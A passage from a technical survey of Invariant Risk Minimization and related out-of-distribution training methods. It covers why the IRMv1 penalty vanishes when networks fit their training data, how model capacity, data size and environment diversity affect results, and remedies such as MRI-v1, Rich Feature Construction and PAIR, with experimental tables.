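The frozen base model cut the error at the test hospital by almost three quarters, although its features made the hospitals easy to tell apart. The first row used a different architecture, so pretraining may not account for all of the gain. IRM could not damage the frozen features, yet it still did slightly worse than ERM. Turning off weight decay helped more than either OOD loss, but Galstyan and colleagues report only one penalty strength for each loss.

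### Repairs to the objective

Later variants of IRM fix some of these failures. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a loss called MRI-v1, which requires the average product of output and label, $\mathbb{E}[fY]$, to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit example this average is

$$a(0.9-q)+b(q-0.1),$$

which is independent of $q$ only if $a=b$. The condition therefore excludes every predictor that uses colour, and minimising the loss then gives $a=b=0.8$, the full IRM solution. On image problems such as Colored MNIST, Huh and Baidya report that MRI-v1 strongly outperforms IRMv1 and comes close to the best possible accuracy in new environments.

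MRI-v1 also provably removes all spurious features in linear problems. The proof does not assume normal distributions, but it still requires more environments than spurious dimensions, so MRI-v1 does not solve the shortage of environments.

MRI-v1 also assumes that labels have the same distribution in every environment, which is not true of the wildlife cameras or of the toy regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues. The right predictor in the toy problem is $X_1$, but the average of $X_1Y$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 would reject it.

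A network can satisfy IRM by recognising which environment an example comes from. To counter this, Guo and colleagues add a penalty that makes the features of each label overlap across environments, which gives IRM shared features to compare. The penalty considerably improved accuracy on their version of Colored MNIST. But like any method that matches features within each label, it can fail when the mix of examples with a given label changes between environments.

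## Capacity mismatch between the model and the method

The failures in the previous section can occur even with unlimited data. When data are limited, the outcome also depends on the model's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can represent. The term *capacity mismatch* has no single definition and can refer to two opposite problems. A model may be so large that it fits every training example, so the penalty has no effect. Or the trainable part of the model may be too small to represent a good invariant predictor, so the penalty makes the model discard useful features. The first problem requires a smaller model or more data, and the second requires a larger model.

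### How a perfect fit removes the penalty

Take a task with labels +1 and −1, and multiply the network's output by the true label. The result, $z$, is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss for one example is then $\log(1+e^{-z})$, also known as the logistic loss. IRMv1 multiplies the output by a scale $w=1$ and takes the derivative with respect to that scale:

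$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\log\!\big(1+e^{-wz}\big)\Big|_{w=1}=-z\,\sigma(-z),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

| Score $z$ | Loss | Squared derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 |

The penalty for an environment is the square of the average derivative. Correct answers contribute negative terms to the average and wrong answers contribute positive ones, and the two cancel when the network's confidence matches its accuracy. IRMv1 can detect that colour on Colored MNIST is more reliable in one training environment than in the other only if the network gets some examples right and others wrong.

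Once the network fits every training example, it makes no training errors that could show whether it relies on shape or colour. Very high confidence then brings the penalty close to zero in both environments. One network might recognise shapes and memorise the randomly flipped labels, while another might rely on colour and memorise the exceptions. If both reach $z=10$ on every image, both have a penalty of 0.0000002.

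A larger penalty weight does not solve this. With $\lambda$ at one million, the weighted penalty is about 0.2 at $z=10$ but only about two billionths at $z=20$. When every score is above about 1.3, raising all the scores reduces both the loss and the penalty, so training can lower the penalty by making the model more confident instead of more invariant. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version of this result. On data that a classifier can separate perfectly, the IRMv1 penalty favours large margins, which means high scores relative to the size of the weights.

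V-REx and GroupDRO lose their signal in a similar way, because both depend on differences between losses. With $\beta=100$ and losses of 0.10 and 0.20 in two environments, V-REx gives their gradients weights of −4 and +6. Once the losses have fallen to 0.001 and 0.002, the weights are 0.95 and 1.05, which makes V-REx almost the same as ERM. At these lower losses, one GroupDRO step with $\eta=1$ changes equal weights by less than a thousandth, and even extreme weights would only multiply gradients that are already close to zero.

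Sagawa and colleagues combined GroupDRO with strong regularisation, such as heavy weight decay or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting every example. CORAL's penalty compares features rather than losses, so it can stay above zero even when the network fits every example perfectly.

A vanished penalty can explain why an OOD loss performs the same as ERM, but not why it performs much worse. On the wildlife photographs, IRM scored less than half as high as ERM even on images from the training cameras. A network that had memorised its training data and escaped the penalty should have scored about as well as ERM.

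### A theorem about fitting every example

Wald and colleagues prove that the problem is not specific to these losses. They study a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an input $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ dimensions. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a normal distribution:

$$\mathbf{x}\sim N\big(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal, $\mu_s$ is a spurious signal at right angles to it, and $\theta$ is a number between −1 and 1. Environments differ only in $\theta$, which determines how strongly the spurious signal follows the label and in which direction. The classifier's error in an environment is

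$$\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf{w})=Q\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mu_c+\theta\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mu_s}{\sigma\|\mathbf{w}\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The *robust error* is the highest error for any $\theta$. If the invariant part of the fraction is 2 and the spurious part is 0, the error is 2.3% in every environment. If both parts are 2, the error falls to 0.003% at $\theta=1$ but rises to 50% at $\theta=-1$.

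A classifier *interpolates* when it fits every training example. Wald and colleagues also require a margin, although it can be arbitrarily small:

$$\frac{y_i\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}>\gamma\,\sigma\sqrt{d}\quad\text{for every training example } i$$

There are two training environments with $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, both more than 65, and $N$ in total. The theorem assumes that $\theta_1=1$, that $\gamma$ is at most $1/(4\sqrt N)$, and that $\theta_2$ is above $-N_1\gamma/\sqrt{288N_2}$. Under these conditions, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension $d>N$ for which three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

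1. A two-stage algorithm, which need not fit every example, brings the robust error below any chosen target.
2. A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any learning rule whose classifier separates the data with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

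The third statement covers every possible training loss. It holds even though an invariant classifier, $\mathbf{w}=\mu_c$, fits all the data. With so many dimensions, the training data contain too little information to distinguish this classifier from others that fit as well or better.

In the proof, the linear classifier's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ is, apart from a negligible part, a weighted sum of the training examples, $\sum_i\beta_i y_i\mathbf{x}_i$. In high dimensions these examples are nearly orthogonal, so fitting each one with a margin roughly requires giving it a positive weight. Every example from the first environment contains a copy of the spurious signal, so the positive weights add these copies together.

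If $\theta_2=0$, the examples from the second environment contain no spurious signal to cancel the sum. The weights in the first environment would have to add up to zero, so some of its examples would lack the positive weight they need. If all the weights are equal, the environments have 800 and 100 examples, and the spurious signal is twice as long as the invariant one, then $\mathbf{w}^\top\mu_s$ is about 3.6 times $\mathbf{w}^\top\mu_c$, and at $\theta=-1$ the classifier is wrong more often than right.

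The condition on $\theta_2$ is mild. For two environments of equal size and the largest permitted margin, it only requires $\theta_2$ to be above about −0.01. It holds when the shortcut points the same way across training environments but differs in strength, which is the situation IRM is designed for.

The condition on signal strength is more restrictive because the spurious signal generally has to be sufficiently stronger than the invariant one. The two can be similarly strong if the second environment is very small, but the theorem's constants would require that environment to be thousands of times smaller than the first. The theorem also shows only that such problems exist, not that every large model faces one. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear networks but do not prove this.

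### Simulations and a test on Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 examples at $\theta_1=1$ and 100 at $\theta_2=0$. They trained linear models of increasing dimension with ERM, IRMv1, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL and a similar feature-matching method. In low dimensions, the OOD losses gave considerably higher robust accuracy than ERM. Beyond roughly 100 dimensions, all these methods fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy approached that of ERM. IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. CORAL also lost its advantage, although its penalty does not depend on the training loss.

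The two-stage algorithm kept its advantage as the dimension grew. It works as follows:

1. Split the data from each environment in half.
2. Use the first halves to train one large classifier per environment, without any penalty.
3. Use the second halves to choose how much weight each classifier's output gets in the final prediction, subject to an invariance constraint.

The last step has only two trainable numbers, so it cannot memorise the data it uses to measure invariance. In the simulation, the ideal choice gives zero weight to the first environment's classifier, which has learned the spurious signal.

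In a second experiment, on Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues trained a linear classifier on random features computed from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. They added a penalty on the difference in the rate of missed positives between land and water backgrounds. The penalty reduced this difference while the classifier still made training errors. With about 1,000 features or more, the classifier fitted all the training data and the penalty had no effect. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

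Freezing the base model therefore does not guarantee that the trainable part is small enough. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so even a linear head can fit a few thousand images perfectly. Whether it does depends on the number of parameters, how easily the features separate the labels, and how long training continues.

### Wider networks on Colored MNIST

Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the small network that most IRM papers use on Colored MNIST. The default width is 390 units per hidden layer. In wider networks, nearly all of the IRM variants they tested became less accurate on average across test environments with different relations between colour and label. They repeated each experiment ten times.

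IRMv1 works on the default network even though it has about 0.3 million parameters, six times the number of training images. The network's training accuracy in the original experiments was 70.8%, so it had not memorised the flipped labels. Having enough parameters to memorise the data is a problem only if the network does memorise it during training. A wider network probably does so sooner, which leaves less time for the penalty to act.

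Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, compared a three-layer network of about 0.3 million parameters with a ResNet-18 of 11.7 million. IRMv1's test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 65.7% with the small network and 64.7% with the ResNet, which is almost forty times larger. The one-point difference is less than the standard deviation of 1.6 points across the small network's runs. The two networks also process images differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

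During the last 50 epochs, the ResNet's IRMv1 penalty approached zero, but its test accuracy stayed lower than with two modified versions of IRMv1. A near-zero penalty is therefore not a sign that the network has become invariant.

### A low loss is enough, even without memorisation

Yoshida and Slavakis also prove that the training loss limits the size of the IRMv1 penalty. Suppose that the losses over all training environments sum to at most $\delta$, and that changing the scale $w$ by some amount changes the derivative by at most $L$ times that amount. Then in every training environment,

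$$\left(\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial w}\right)^2\le 2L\delta.$$

The proof uses one gradient step on the scale. A step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least the squared derivative divided by $2L$. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the squared derivative cannot exceed $2L\delta$. A network that reaches a low loss through spurious features therefore also has a low penalty, even if it has not fitted every example exactly.

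Similar training environments make this more likely. Yoshida and Slavakis tested a linear regression problem with five invariant measurements and five spurious ones. The target was the sum of the invariant measurements plus noise with variance 1, and each spurious measurement was the target plus noise with variance $e^2$. They set $e=0.2$ in one environment and varied it in the other.

Averaging the five spurious measurements gives a predictor with a squared error of $e^2/5$, while the invariant predictor has an error of 1 everywhere. The second and third columns of the table give the calculated error and IRMv1 penalty of this spurious predictor in the second environment. The last two columns give the measured errors in the weights that IRMv1 learned, relative to the ideal weights of 1 for the invariant measurements and 0 for the spurious ones.

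| $e$ in the second environment | Squared error of the spurious predictor | Its IRMv1 penalty | IRMv1: error in invariant weights | IRMv1: error in spurious weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.56 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

As the second environment becomes more like the first, the spurious predictor gets a lower loss and a much lower penalty, and IRMv1 relies on it more. The model has only ten weights and 2,000 training examples, so overparameterisation cannot be the cause. Adding environments does not help much if they are all similar. The error in the invariant weights was 1.18 with five environments between 0.1 and 0.5, and 0.68 with three environments spread between 0.1 and 1.

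Large networks make the same weakness worse because they can reach a low loss in more ways. To counter this, Yoshida and Slavakis square the derivative for each example before averaging, so that the derivatives from right and wrong answers no longer cancel. One version of their method gives extra weight to the environment with the highest penalty, and the other also penalises the variance of the penalties across environments. The second version raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%.

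These changes may delay the problem but cannot remove it. If every example has a score of 10, the squared derivative is 0.0000002 for each, so the new penalties also vanish. On PACS, with art paintings held out, the variance version scored 75.9%, IRMv1 75.5% and ERM 76.7%.

### Sparse IRM and Bayesian IRM

Two earlier methods were designed to address IRM's poor results with large networks. Sparse IRM, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2022, trains a mask that switches off part of the network. This reduces the network's ability to fit the training data and is meant to filter out spurious features. *RELand* (2023), which applies IRM to estimating landmine risk, instead uses a small network from the start.

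Bayesian IRM, which Lin and colleagues published in the same year, keeps the full network but changes the penalty to compare probability distributions over heads, one for each environment, instead of single best heads. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) describe the idea in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*. With little data, many different heads fit an environment about equally well, and a single best head can look better than it is. If the features are invariant, the distributions should agree across environments.

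In Zhang and colleagues' width experiment, these two methods and BLOC-IRM, which their paper introduced, performed best at widths of 800 and above. BLOC-IRM trains a separate head for each environment, averages the heads, and penalises features for which the average head is not optimal in each environment. At the default width, IRMv1 left little to improve. Trained in small batches, it reached 68.3%, compared with 68.7% for Bayesian IRM and 68.8% for Sparse IRM.

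Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on five harder datasets. In the first two, they planted a shortcut, either an object's colour or a handwritten digit added to a photograph. In CelebA, the task is to recognise a smile, and the shortcut is hair colour. The table gives average accuracy (%) over several test environments.

| Method | Coloured objects | Photographs with digits | CelebA | VLCS | PACS |
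|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.1 | 40.4 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| IRMv1 | 64.4 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| Sparse IRM | 65.0 | 62.2 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 69.5 |
| Bayesian IRM | 65.1 | 63.0 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| BLOC-IRM | 66.0 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 63.6 | 70.3 |

IRMv1 beats ERM by more than 20 points on the two datasets with planted shortcuts, so it can work with a network that has millions of parameters. Sparse IRM and Bayesian IRM, which are designed to limit the effects of excess capacity, improve on IRMv1 by at most 1.5 points there and stay within a point of ERM on VLCS and PACS. If excess capacity were the main reason for IRM's poor results on VLCS and PACS, these two methods should have helped more.

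Yoshida and Naganuma found that IRMv1 and Bayesian IRM achieve their relatively high test accuracy on Colored MNIST with predictions close to 50% confidence. This may be because the derivative, $-z\,\sigma(-z)$, is close to zero both for very large scores and for scores near zero. A network can therefore avoid the penalty by memorising the data, which leaves its reliance on colour intact, or by making very low-confidence predictions, which at least weakens that reliance.

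### When the trainable part is too small

The opposite problem arises when the model cannot represent a good invariant predictor. In an example from Arjovsky, the target depends on the square of an invariant quantity, but the model can only fit straight lines. The only predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint then ignores the input.

Suppose $Y=H^2$, where $H$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best predictor of the form $\hat Y=aH$ has $a=2$ in the first environment and $a=2.8$ in the second. IRM therefore treats $H$ as a spurious feature, although $H$ determines $Y$ exactly. A strong IRM penalty drives $a$ to zero, which gives mean squared errors of 10 and 43. ERM gives $a\approx2.57$, with errors of 2.7 and 4.1. If the model could also use $H^2$ as an input, the best coefficient on $H^2$ would be 1 in both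 environments.

This applies to a linear head on a frozen base model if the head cannot extract the invariant information from the features. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, the rule that labels both environments correctly isn't linear, so a linear head would look unstable and the penalty would push it to ignore the input.

A low-rank adapter can change the features, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a layer with weights $W_0$ receives $k$ spurious directions, and $P$ is the projection onto them. The layer ignores these directions if its weights become

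$$W_0(I-P)=W_0-W_0P.$$

The correction $-W_0P$ has rank at most $k$. An adapter of rank 4 can therefore make one layer ignore four such directions, but not five if $W_0$ maps them to independent outputs. This isn't a strict limit for the whole network, since many layers usually have adapters and the head can ignore some directions by itself. Adapters could also fail because they are too large, since even 8,000 trainable parameters in one matrix may be enough to fit a small dataset.

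Arjovsky suggests weakening the penalty when capacity is limited, so that the model loses some invariance but keeps its predictive power. This would avoid the worst outcome in the example, but it would also move the model back towards ERM.

A small trainable part does not always cause failure. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear head on its 768 features. They built three kinds of shortcut into each of three text-classification tasks. For example, they inserted a word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. IRMv1 and ERM trained the same weights.

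IRMv1 beat ERM at test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower in distribution. The conditions suited the penalty. The head had only 768 weights for a two-label task and at least 70,000 training examples, so it could not memorise the data. The frozen features also contained enough information for a linear head to do the task without the shortcut.

However, the tests reversed the shortcut completely, which gives the largest possible advantage to a method that ignores it. Galstyan and colleagues also used IRM to train only a head on a frozen base model, and on their tissue slides it did slightly worse than ERM. Even with a suitable capacity, IRM can help only when there is a misleading feature to remove.

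### Why high capacity was expected to help

Arjovsky expected invariance to be more likely to work with high-capacity models. A large network is more likely to contain a good invariant predictor, which avoids the problem in the quadratic example. Arjovsky also argued that ERM most needs improving in overparameterised models, because gradient descent tends to find the simplest solution that fits the data. If predicting the label from the invariant feature takes a weight of 10 and predicting it from the spurious one takes a weight of 0.1, gradient descent will favour the spurious one. An invariance penalty could rule out the spurious feature because its relation to the label changes across environments.

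The later results are consistent with the first part of this argument, about what the model can represent, but they show a difficulty with the second. IRM's theory compares average labels given the features, which assumes enough data in each environment to estimate those averages. Once the network has memorised the data, the training labels no longer show how reliable a feature is, so the penalty cannot detect the change in reliability that Arjovsky wanted it to use. Arjovsky acknowledged the need for sufficient data and suggested adapting the theory to finite samples.

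Arjovsky's analysis also implies that higher-capacity models need more training environments. A nonlinear model with $q$ parameters and $p$ features needs more than $q/p$ environments, according to an argument that counts equations. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and 2,048 final features, so it would need over 12,000. Arjovsky calls this kind of bound very pessimistic, and it relies on an assumption about how varied the environments are, which Arjovsky could not show to hold in general.

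A model can meet both requirements if the part that represents the features is large but the part trained under the penalty is small. The two-stage method of Wald and colleagues and the frozen language model of Grunenwald and colleagues both have this structure. A base model suits this structure well because it can learn rich features from other data before the penalty is applied. Full fine-tuning loses this advantage because it trains every weight on a small set of adaptation data.

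### Which experiments changed only the capacity

To show that capacity causes the failure, an experiment has to change the size of the model and keep everything else the same.

| Experiment | What changed in size | Pretrained? | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald and colleagues, simulation | Number of input dimensions | No | The noise level changed as well |
| Wald and colleagues, Waterbirds | Number of features given to a linear head | Yes, a frozen ResNet-18 | Measured a fairness penalty, not IRM or accuracy in new environments |
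| Zhang and colleagues | Width of a small network | No | One artificial dataset |
| Yoshida and Slavakis | Small network or ResNet-18 | Not the variable tested | The architecture changed as well |

Zhang and colleagues' width experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of capacity, but it used a small network on Colored MNIST. The Waterbirds experiment used a pretrained model but varied only the input to its head, so it provides little evidence about full fine-tuning. None of these experiments varied the size of a large pretrained model, or the rank of an adapter on one, while holding the pretraining data, adaptation data and tuning fixed.

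Comparisons between existing base models cannot fill this gap, because larger models usually also differ in their pretraining. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, V-REx's advantage on one Llama model disappeared on another of almost the same size, so better pretraining is a more likely explanation than greater capacity.

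## Too little adaptation data, too few environments or too little training

Whether a network memorises its training data depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. IRM's poor results on base models could therefore come from too few examples in each environment, too few environments (or environments that are too alike), or too few optimisation steps. If so, more data or longer training would fix the problem.

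Fixing one shortage can worsen another. Dividing 50,000 examples into 50 environments instead of two leaves only 1,000 in each. Training longer on the same examples gives the network more time to memorise them.

### Fewer examples per environment

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, reduced the number of examples in Colored MNIST and trained small networks from random weights. The table gives accuracy (%) in the test environment.

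| Method | 25,000 examples per environment | 12,500 examples per environment |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.9 | 58.5 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| Meta-IRM | 70.4 | 68.3 |

ERM scored 16.4% with the full data. With half the data, IRMv1's test score fell by eight points but its score rose by two in an environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, so it had started to use colour more. With 6,250 examples per environment, IRMv1 and V-REx became even more like ERM. The IRMv1 penalty was close to zero at all three dataset sizes, so it didn't reveal this change.

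Meta-IRM, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, held up much better. It takes a trial gradient step in one environment $i$, measures the loss of the resulting network in another environment $j$, and updates the original weights to reduce that loss. For a small step size $\alpha$,

$$R^j\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla R^i(\theta)\big)\approx R^j(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla R^i(\theta)^\top\nabla R^j(\theta),$$

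so the method favours weights for which an improvement in one environment is also an improvement in the other. When Bae and colleagues used the same environment for both parts, test accuracy fell to 13.6%.

Memorisation is a more likely cause of IRMv1's decline than noisy estimates. The network memorises a smaller dataset sooner, which removes the penalty's signal. Noise is probably not the cause, because the agreement between colour and label differs by 10 percentage points between the two training environments. With 6,250 examples in each, the standard error of this difference is only about 0.6 points, so simple counting would detect it.

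With 100 examples per environment, the standard error would be 5 points, and the estimate itself would become unreliable. The wildlife dataset has about 630 photographs per camera and 182 possible labels, which is an average of fewer than four photographs per label at each camera.

### How much data IRM needs in theory

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the *sample complexity* of the two methods, which is the number of examples a method needs to get close to its target with high probability. Suppose training chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of models and should succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$. ERM gets within $\nu$ of the lowest possible average loss if the number of examples exceeds

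$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on the loss. For IRM, they analysed a version that minimises the average loss among models whose penalty is at most $\epsilon$. How it compares with ERM depends on where the spurious relation comes from.

**Covariate shift.** Here the average label for a given input is the same in every environment, and only the mix of inputs changes. ERM and IRM both converge to the right model. IRM needs

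$$\max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

examples, where $L'$ is an upper limit on the size of the derivative in the penalty. When there are many models to choose from, the first term is the larger one, and it is almost the same as ERM's requirement. With a million models and $\delta=0.01$, it is about 4% higher.

**Effects of the label and hidden causes.** A spurious feature may instead be an effect of the label, like colour on Colored MNIST, or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then converges to the wrong model however much data it gets. For linear and polynomial models, IRM brings the squared distance between its weights and the right ones below $\epsilon$ if the number of examples exceeds

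$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

The distance itself is then at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. The guarantee also requires the number of environments to grow like $d^p$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions and a polynomial of degree $p$. For the 2,048 final features of a ResNet-50, this is on the order of 2,000 environments for a linear model and four million for a quadratic one. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, and IRM may need fewer in practice.

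Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 examples. In the three versions where colour depended on the label, on a hidden cause or on both, IRM had a lower test error than ERM, which did badly at every size. With a hidden cause, however, IRM's error was still 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while ERM's was about 70%. In the fourth version, shape determined the label exactly, and colour predicted it only because some combinations of colour and shape were more common in the data. This is covariate shift, and the two methods did about equally well.

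Many image datasets may resemble the fourth version. People label photographs by looking at them, so the label depends on the picture, not the other way round. For such data, the theory predicts that ERM and IRM will perform equally well, even with more photographs. However, the theory assumes that every environment contains the same range of inputs. A new camera with an unfamiliar background breaks this assumption, so ERM can fail there, but the theory doesn't guarantee that IRM would succeed.

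More data can even make ERM rely less on a shortcut. Suppose that the invariant features determine the correct label exactly, that a shortcut agrees with it a fraction $\gamma$ of the time, and that random errors then flip a fraction $\eta$ of the labels. A network that fits all $n$ training examples has to memorise the ones that its main feature gets wrong. If it uses the shortcut instead of the invariant features, it has to memorise an additional

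$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

examples. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.25$, this is 50 examples out of 1,000, but 5,000 out of 100,000.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) proves a related result for overparameterised linear classifiers. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so it learns the shortcut if using the invariant features would increase the weights more than memorising the extra examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Memorising these examples takes larger weights as $n$ grows. In the paper's simulations, more data reduced ERM's errors even on examples where the shortcut was wrong.

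This does not happen on Colored MNIST, because colour matches the training labels more often than shape does. A network that uses shape therefore has to memorise more labels than one that uses colour, and extra data only strengthens ERM's reliance on colour.

### Environments that are too alike

If colour agrees with the label equally often in every training environment, IRM can't detect that the relation is unstable, even with a million examples. Small differences between environments are also hard to use. Suppose colour on Colored MNIST agreed with the label 86% and 84% of the time, instead of 90% and 80%. The average would be the same, but the IRMv1 penalty on a colour classifier would be 25 times smaller. The penalty weight at which shape becomes the better choice would rise from about 20 to more than 450. With 1,000 examples per environment, the standard error of the difference would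 be 1.6 points, almost as large as the 2-point difference.

Yoshida and Slavakis try to create more variety by giving some environments negative weights when combining their penalties. If colour agrees 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, weights of 2 and −1 simulate an environment where it agrees 100% of the time, and weights of −1 and 2 simulate one where it agrees 70%. If the rates are 86% and 84%, the same weights give only 88% and 82%. The technique enlarges existing differences, so it doesn't help when the environments are identical.

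In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) report that even ERM performs better when the training environments differ more. They trained on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested in an environment where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy (%).

| Colour agrees with the label in training | ERM | V-REx | IRM |
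|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3 | 28.0 | 15.2 |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5 | 49.4 | 57.4 |

They also swapped the colours of test images to measure how much the models depended on colour. In the environment with 90% agreement, the swap changed ERM's accuracy by 55 points after training on the similar environments and by 33 after training on the dissimilar ones. For IRM, the corresponding changes were 67 and 10 points.

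ERM probably improves because colour becomes less predictive than shape in the pooled data, not because the environments differ. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the first version's pooled data and 70% in the second's, while shape agrees 75% of the time. Two identical environments with 70% agreement would give ERM the same pooled data. A regression experiment in the same paper can't separate these explanations either, because the spurious measurement is much noisier on average in the more varied data. The paper's theorems don't resolve this, since they assume only an upper limit on the shift between environments, which identical environments also satisfy.

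IRM does use the difference between environments, and it went from 13 points behind ERM to 8 points ahead. But that difference is not the only factor, since the original IRM experiments reached 66.9% with training rates of 90% and 80%. Zheng and Teng got only 64.5% from a network trained on greyscale images, compared with 73.0% in the original experiments, so their training was probably less effective in general.

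### When to switch on the penalty

On Colored MNIST, a strong penalty can prevent a network from learning even the invariant feature. A classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time. If it answers with confidence $p$, its IRMv1 penalty is zero at $p=0.5$, where it makes no real prediction, and at $p=0.75$, where its confidence matches its accuracy. In between, the penalty is positive. At $p=0.6$, the squared derivatives in the two environments sum to 0.0074, so a penalty weight of 10,000 adds 74 to the training objective. The ordinary loss, summed over both environments, is only 0.16 lower there than at $p=0.5$.

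A network that starts without useful features therefore tends to keep giving nearly the same output for every input. Training it with ERM first avoids this, but Krueger and colleagues found with V-REx that the penalty has little effect once the network has memorised the training labels.

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) varied how long they trained a network with ERM before switching to each of nine OOD methods on Colored MNIST. They tried 0 to 250 epochs of ERM and five penalty weights, and picked the best results using the test data. Without the ERM stage, all nine methods failed. An ERM stage that was too long could reduce accuracy by more than 20 points. Even with the best length, every method scored below the 72.1% of a network trained on images without colour.

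They then trained that colour-free network further with each of six methods, using the largest penalty weight they had tried. Test accuracy still fell as training continued, because the ordinary loss made the networks rely on colour again. The penalties were too strong for a network to learn from scratch but too weak to preserve a good solution, so more training steps alone would not solve the problem.

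Their remedy, Rich Feature Construction, gives the network many useful features before the OOD method begins:

1. Train a network with ERM and divide the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to minimise the loss of the worse group, which forces it to find other features. Repeat if necessary, using the groups from all earlier networks.
3. Train one final network to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones, with a separate linear head for each.

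The table gives test accuracy (%) on Colored MNIST from different starting points.

| Method | Random weights | After an ERM stage | Rich features | Rich features, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| ERM | 27.3 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 35.6 |

Rich features removed the need to guess the length of the ERM stage, but ERM still relied heavily on colour. On the WILDS tissue slides, however, which have no planted shortcut, rich features helped ERM about as much as they helped the OOD losses. Zhang and colleagues built the features in two rounds, froze them and trained only a head. ERM reached 78.6% at the new hospital, IRMv1 79.1% and V-REx 79.5%, with standard deviations of two to three points. Without rich features, all three were close to 70%.

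### Changing the penalty weight during training

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the ordinary loss and the penalties as separate goals. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution improves one goal without worsening another. Training on a weighted sum cannot reach every such solution. Suppose three networks have (ordinary loss, penalty) values of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three are Pareto optimal, but no fixed penalty weight gives the middle one the lowest weighted sum.

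PAIR starts with an ERM stage. At every step after that, it recalculates the weights of the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty to move them towards a chosen balance that strongly favours the penalties.

Combining the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties also fixes a flaw in IRMv1. In the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1 accepts a predictor that uses colour, with losses of 0.15 and 0.17 in the two training environments. The correct predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both, so V-REx penalises the colour-based predictor but not the correct one. Chen and colleagues prove that, in problems of this type, only the predictors that full IRM accepts satisfy both conditions.

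On six WILDS datasets, they compared PAIR with the published results for ERM and IRMv1, and with fixed weights for the same two penalties.

| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | Both penalties, fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 70.3 | 64.2 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Satellite land use, worst region | 32.3 | 30.0 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
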